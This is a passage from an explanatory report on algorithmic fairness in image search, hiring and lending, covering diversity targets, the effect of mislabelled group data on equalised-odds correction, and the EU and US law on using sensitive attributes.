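Some of Sühr and colleagues' participants applied their own fairness rules. A few wrote that they had aimed for equal numbers of men and women, and some had favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in another. Such people may choose the same number of women whatever the ranking. All the participants were online workers paid a small fee to make an imaginary hire, so their choices are only a rough guide to what an employer would do with real money at stake.

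### What people count as diverse

The experiments so far measure diversity by counting people in categories. Srinivasan and others tried to capture which sets of pictures viewers see as socially diverse. According to Oesterling and colleagues, the method uses text descriptions to extract the parts of an image's embedding that relate to differences between people, then picks images one at a time so that the set covers more of these differences. Human annotators judge whether the result looks more diverse than an ordinary page of search results.

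Asking annotators which of two pages is more diverse can capture differences such as lifestyle, religion and cultural background, for which image collections seldom have labels. It also avoids sorting everyone into a fixed list of groups. But an operator cannot tell from these judgements how many women a page of engineers should show, and annotators from another country might judge the same pages differently. Oesterling and colleagues accept that their metric, which does compare a page with a target, may not always match people's perceptions of representation.

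People's views of fairness also depend on the stakes. Sühr and colleagues cite a study by Srivastava and others in which online workers strongly preferred demographic parity to other definitions of fairness, but tended to put accuracy first when the stakes were high. Asking the public would therefore not yield a single target for every kind of search.

### Equal shares, workforce shares or the pool's shares

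How much a page of results has to change depends on the target. About 13% of US engineers were women at the time of Kay and colleagues' audit, so showing equal numbers of women and men would change a page of engineers far more than matching the workforce's share of women would.

Wang and colleagues defend equal shares of men and women for neutral queries because someone who types "a person is cooking" has not asked for either, so the system has no reason to prefer one. Kay and colleagues add an argument from research on television, which suggests that people are less likely to see themselves in a job if they rarely see anyone like them doing it. A girl who searches for "engineer" and sees almost only men may be discouraged, even if the results are statistically accurate. Equal shares may make the results look worse to users at first, but Kay and colleagues suggest that this could fade as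 users' idea of the job changes.

The main argument for matching results to workforce shares comes from Singh and Joachims, who point out that viewers may take the results for a sample of real workers. A page of engineers that is half women would then mislead them. Matching the workforce would also require only small changes to most pages and have little effect on how users rate them. However, the workforce may itself reflect discrimination, which the results would then help to make look normal. The experiment on familiar jobs somewhat weakens the arguments for both workforce shares and balance. If going from 13% to 50% women raises viewers' estimates by less than 3 percentage points, a balanced page neither misleads viewers much nor does much, on its own, to change their minds.

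For LinkedIn, Geyik and colleagues set each group's target share of the results to its share of the qualified candidates, which amounts to equal opportunity. The rule is easy to explain because if 30% of the qualified people in a city are women, a recruiter will see about 30% women in the results. The system can also calculate the target for any search without outside statistics.

This argument is strongest when the people in the results benefit from appearing there, as job candidates do. It is weaker for stock photographs of engineers, because the women pictured are not competing for anything and their share of the image pool depends on what photographers and websites chose to publish.

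Even in hiring, "the pool" can mean several things. Sühr and colleagues set their target at 42%, the share of women among all TaskRabbit workers, although women made up only 30% of each list. LinkedIn's rule would have used the share of women among workers who matched the job and city. If women are less likely to list a skill they have, those who don't list it drop out of that pool before re-ranking, and a ranking that matches its target exactly will still leave them out.

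## Where group labels come from and what happens when they are wrong

An operator has to know who belongs to which group, whichever target it picks. Equalised odds post-processing and reject-option classification both need the group label at decision time. A lender can ask for it on the application form, where the law allows. An image archive usually has only the photograph, so annotators, a classifier or the search model must infer the group from appearance. For the captioned collections MS-COCO and Flickr30K, Kong and colleagues took each person's gender from gendered words in the caption, so the label records what the caption writer assumed. The fair classifiers that are not given the group still use an estimate of it, which can also be wrong.

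### Equalised odds with imperfect group labels

In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) analysed a lender whose past records put some people in the wrong group. The lender uses these records to work out the four probabilities in Hardt and colleagues' method, then applies them to new applicants, whose true groups it knows. For example, a classifier may have guessed the gender of past customers, while new customers state theirs.

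Awasthi and colleagues prove that the correction cannot widen the gap in true positive rates or the gap in false positive rates if two conditions hold:

- Among people with the same true group and the same outcome, errors in the group label are unrelated to the model's prediction.
- For each outcome, the error rates of the labels in the two groups add up to at most 100%, and neither is 100% on its own.

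They also give a limit on the gap that remains. If A is the true group and A′ the recorded one, then for each outcome y

gap after ≤ gap before × F

F = Pr{A = 1 | A′ = 0, Y = y} + Pr{A = 0 | A′ = 1, Y = y}

For repayers, F is the share of those recorded in group 0 who really belong to group 1, plus the share of those recorded in group 1 who really belong to group 0. It is 0 when every label is right.

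The second lender from earlier, which had only yes-or-no predictions, shows how this works. It accepted 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group 0, compared with 70% and 30% in group 1, and each group had 60 of each. Suppose its records put 10% of each group in the other one. The true positive rate recorded for group 0 is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70%, or 79%, and the one for group 1 is 71%. The recorded false positive rates are 21% and 29%. To equalise these, the lender solves

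0.21 p₁₀ + 0.79 p₀₀ = 0.29

0.79 p₁₀ + 0.21 p₀₀ = 0.71

and flips 13.8% of group 0's decisions at random, when correct records would have led it to flip 16.7%. Group 0's actual true positive rate falls to 71.7%, which leaves a gap of 1.7 percentage points. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates. Before any correction, the gap was 10 points and the lender made 192 − 12, or 180, correct decisions out of 240.

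| Wrong labels in each group | Remaining gap, in points | Limit from the theorem | Correct decisions out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 168 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 2 | 170 |
| 30% | 5.6 | 6 | 175 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 180 |
| 60% | 11.5 | 12 | 178 |

Random errors mix the groups together in the records, so the lender sees a smaller gap than the real one and corrects too little. When 50% of the labels are wrong, the recorded groups look identical and the lender changes nothing. Above 50%, most people recorded in group 0 belong to group 1, so the lender makes decisions worse for the group its model already served badly.

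Up to that point, wrong labels make the lender more accurate, because the lender sacrifices fewer good decisions. Awasthi and colleagues prove this for balanced cases like this one, and it usually held in their simulations of other cases, with small exceptions.

The guarantee is weaker for small groups. Suppose 900 repayers belong to group 0 and 100 to group 1, and 10% of the labels in each group are wrong. Then 180 repayers are labeled group 1, and half of them are really from group 0. F is 0.51, so the theorem guarantees only that the gap shrinks by roughly half.

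### When the correction makes things worse

The condition about unrelated errors matters even when very few labels are wrong. In one of Awasthi and colleagues' counterexamples, the groups are the same size, and a model accepts 65% of repayers in group 0, 60% of repayers in group 1 and no defaulters. The only label errors are that 15% of the group 0 repayers whom the model refused are recorded as group 1. These are only about 5% of group 0's repayers, but because the model refused all of them, group 0's recorded true positive rate rises to 69% and group 1's falls to 57%. To close the recorded gap of 12 points, the lender lowers group 0's real rate to 54%, which leaves group 0 behind group 1 by 6 points when it had been ahead by 5.

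Awasthi and colleagues also tested the method on survey records of 1,885 people. One model predicted whether someone had used a given drug in the past decade, and another predicted their gender from two personality scores and was wrong 40% of the time. The correction still usually narrowed the gender gaps. For amphetamines, the gap fell from 8.5 to 7.6 points among users and from 10.6 to 6.5 among non-users. For cannabis, the gap among non-users rose from 5.2 to 7.3 points. The researchers attributed this to the small sample, because the gap also rose when they used true gender. On the Adult income data, they deliberately mislabelled only people whose outcome the model had predicted wrongly, and the gap grew sharply at moderate error rates.

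The same condition is likely to fail in an image archive, because the similarity score and the group label both come from the picture, often through a single embedding. For example, a classifier may tend to label women in hard hats as men, and the hat probably also raises their similarity to "engineer". The labeling errors would then be concentrated among the highest-scoring women, whom a fairness method most needs to identify.

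The theorem also assumes that true groups are known when decisions are made, but the archive has to choose its results with the same guesses it used to set the rule. If the lender above had to do this with 10% of labels wrong, its remaining gap would be 3.1 points, compared with 1.7 when it knows each new applicant's group. That is still a large improvement on 10 points, but it again assumes the label errors are unrelated to the predictions. Awasthi and colleagues leave the general case to future work.

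Reject-option classification can harm individuals more directly. In the earlier example with six applicants, C belongs to the disadvantaged group and has a 56% chance of repaying, so the bank accepts her with or without the rule. If the bank mistakes her for a member of the advantaged group, it rejects her under the rule, which leaves her worse off than if the bank had not tried to be fair.

### True and predicted labels in image search

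Kong and colleagues' experiments show how much the source of the labels matters. They ran Post-hoc Bias Mitigation, which fills a page with equal numbers from each group, using labels from annotators, from a trained classifier and from CLIP. The gaps are again measured over the top 100 results.

| Source of labels | Gender gap, Occupation 1 | Gender gap, Occupation 2 | Skin-tone gap, Occupation 2 | Recall@100 when balancing skin tone |
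|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.623 | 0.357 | 0.500 | 46.2% |
| Annotators | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41.3% |
| Trained classifier | 0.140 | 0.117 | 0.096 | 37.9% |
| CLIP, group word added to the query | 0.056 | 0.044 | 0.257 | 36.0% |
| CLIP, group word alone | 0.097 | 0.115 | 0.313 | 40.2% |

For gender on Occupation 1, a page balanced with the classifier's labels has about 57 people of one gender and 43 of the other. For skin tone, a page balanced with CLIP's prompts has about 63 people from one group and 37 from the other. Every source of labels gives a more balanced page than no intervention, but the best automatic source for gender works poorly for skin tone, so an operator who had tested only gender would have chosen the wrong method for skin tone.

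Balancing pages with annotators' labels produces a gap of exactly zero because the researchers used the same labels to measure the gap. The people in the pictures might describe themselves differently. For skin tone, balancing with these labels also reduces relevance less than using either the classifier or the prompts, so bad labels cause some of the recall loss from balancing.

Inaccurate labels can still produce a small gap, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a page has 50 images labelled as men and 50 labelled as women. If seven labels in each half are wrong, the page still has 50 men and 50 women. If the only errors are seven men labelled as women, the gap is 0.14. The gap therefore measures the imbalance between the two kinds of error, and the prompts' better result for gender may partly reflect errors that cancel out. The trained classifier achieved an F1 score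 of 92.8% for gender, but its training data were MS-COCO photographs, which differ from the pictures Google returns for occupations.

Kong and colleagues tested a method that uses estimated group probabilities, which allow for doubt, instead of firm labels. The method, FairExpec by Mehrotra and Celis, picks the most relevant set of images in which each group's estimated probabilities add up to half the page. It left a gender gap of 0.250 on Occupation 1 and a skin-tone gap of 0.279 on Occupation 2. Kong and colleagues blame unreliable probabilities and the method's assumption that images are independent, which fails when they all come from the same biased search engine.

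Labels are not the only weak point, as studies have found that images added to the pool can undermine fairness in image retrieval.

### People the labels leave out

Occupation 1 has two gender labels, male and female, so its annotators had to label every non-binary person as one or the other. The skin-tone labels in Occupation 2 are "fair" and "dark", which Kong and colleagues use to represent race. A page of results split evenly between white and Black people would count as perfectly balanced by this measure, even if it showed nobody from East Asia.

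Occupation 2 also lets annotators answer "not applicable" or "cannot determine". Kong and colleagues leave these images out of the gap because, they argue, viewers cannot perceive a group in them either. This makes more sense for a cartoon robot than for a person whose clothing covers their face, but the method treats both the same way. It reserves no places for such people, so they compete on similarity alone. Leaving these images out can also make the results look fairer than they are. A page with 60 "not applicable" images, 20 men and 20 women has a gap of zero, even if most of those 60 are women whom a classifier failed to recognise.

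Religion, class and many disabilities often can't be seen in a photograph. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that religion is very hard to predict or annotate, and point out that adversarial training and methods like CLIP-clip need the same labels. An operator could look for visible signs, such as a headscarf or a wheelchair, but it would then be balancing results by those signs instead of by group membership. Showing more engineers in wheelchairs, for example, would not improve the representation of deaf engineers, and it may strengthen the idea that disability always involves a wheelchair.

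Asking the people pictured for their group labels would be better. A stock photography agency that hires its own models could do so, but this is rarely possible for pictures collected from the web. Awasthi and colleagues describe a training method, developed by Hashimoto and others, that limits the error rate for every group without needing to know who belongs to which group, provided that the training finds the best possible solution. Operators can use this method only if they can retrain their model.

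### Sensitive data under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The list does not include gender or age, so an operator that balances results only by gender or age needs no special permission, though ordinary data protection rules still apply. Skin tone is a harder case because a skin-tone label might well reveal ethnic origin. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that the EU's highest court treats data as sensitive if processing them can reveal a protected characteristic.

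The EU's AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to correct bias. An amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extended this permission because bias can also come from other systems and from the organisations that use them. The extension, Article 4a, has been in force since 27 July 2026 and permits such corrections without requiring them. For systems that are not high-risk, it covers biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It can therefore apply to image search, but the operator would have to show that a skewed page of results is likely to have one of these effects.

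According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an operator that uses sensitive data to correct bias must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must protect the sensitive data, keep other parties from accessing them and record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.

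Some methods can meet this last condition more easily than others. A lender can set its thresholds from a labelled sample and then delete the sample, although it still needs each new applicant's group. Post-hoc Bias Mitigation with stored labels needs a label for every image for as long as the search engine runs. The operator could argue that every search creates a new bias to correct, but it is unclear from the article whether that would satisfy the condition. Labels that CLIP predicts anew for each query would be easier to delete, but for skin tone they left a much larger gap than the trained classifier's labels did.

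### Guessing someone's group from a face

The AI Act also restricts how an operator may obtain labels. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that use individuals' biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Biometric data here include facial images that software has analysed, even if the software cannot identify anyone.

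The ban does not cover gender or skin colour, and *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* distinguishes skin colour from race. A classifier that assigns faces to FairFace's racial categories is closer to what the Act prohibits. Sorting people by a headscarf or a cross falls outside the definition because clothes and accessories are not biometric data, but the resulting religious label could still be sensitive data under the GDPR.

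An exception covers labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The Commission explains that such labelling can help ensure that data represent all groups equally, and its examples include correcting the data behind a hiring algorithm. An image archive could argue that labelling its own pictures is the same kind of activity. But the Commission's examples don't include a search engine that uses racial labels to choose its results, so an operator cannot be sure that the exception applies.

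Systems that escape the ban may still count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) put biometric sorting by the GDPR's sensitive characteristics in this class, subject to some exemptions. The duties for high-risk systems, including checks for bias, start on 2 December 2027. A law firm's guide to the guidelines, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, includes sorting by ethnic origin in the high-risk area but excludes classifying age or gender for advertising. Hiring and credit scoring are high-risk areas in their own right, so whether the rules cover a system used for jobs or loans depends on what it decides. A general image search comes under the rules mainly through the labels it creates. Archives of historical portraits have more freedom because, under the draft guidelines, data about dead people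 are not biometric data.

### US law on treating groups differently

US law mainly concerns decisions about people. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations generally bar lenders from asking applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex, except for purposes such as monitoring mortgage lending. Lenders also may not use these characteristics to decide who gets a loan. A US bank would therefore struggle to use Hardt and colleagues' race-specific thresholds lawfully, even if its labels were accurate.

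The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from treating applicants differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In 1991, Congress specifically banned employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs for these groups on employment-related tests, which almost describes group-specific thresholds. It is less clear how the ban applies to a re-ranker like LinkedIn's, which changes the order of candidates but leaves the choice to the recruiter.

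The same Act prohibits disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that treats everyone alike excludes one group disproportionately without a good business reason. This gives employers a reason to look for gaps between groups, though it doesn't let them close those gaps with separate cut-offs. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority in Executive Order 14281, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Neither step repealed the employment statute, under which workers can still sue, or made it lawful to treat applicants differently by group.

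None of these laws sets a target for the mix of people in a general image search, because the people in the pictures are not applying for anything. The laws matter more when the results are candidates for a job. Another order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), criticises an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in generated pictures, and sets neutrality requirements for large language models that federal agencies buy. A company that sells such models to the government may therefore have to defend any adjustment it makes to their output, but the order does not regulate search engines that serve the public.
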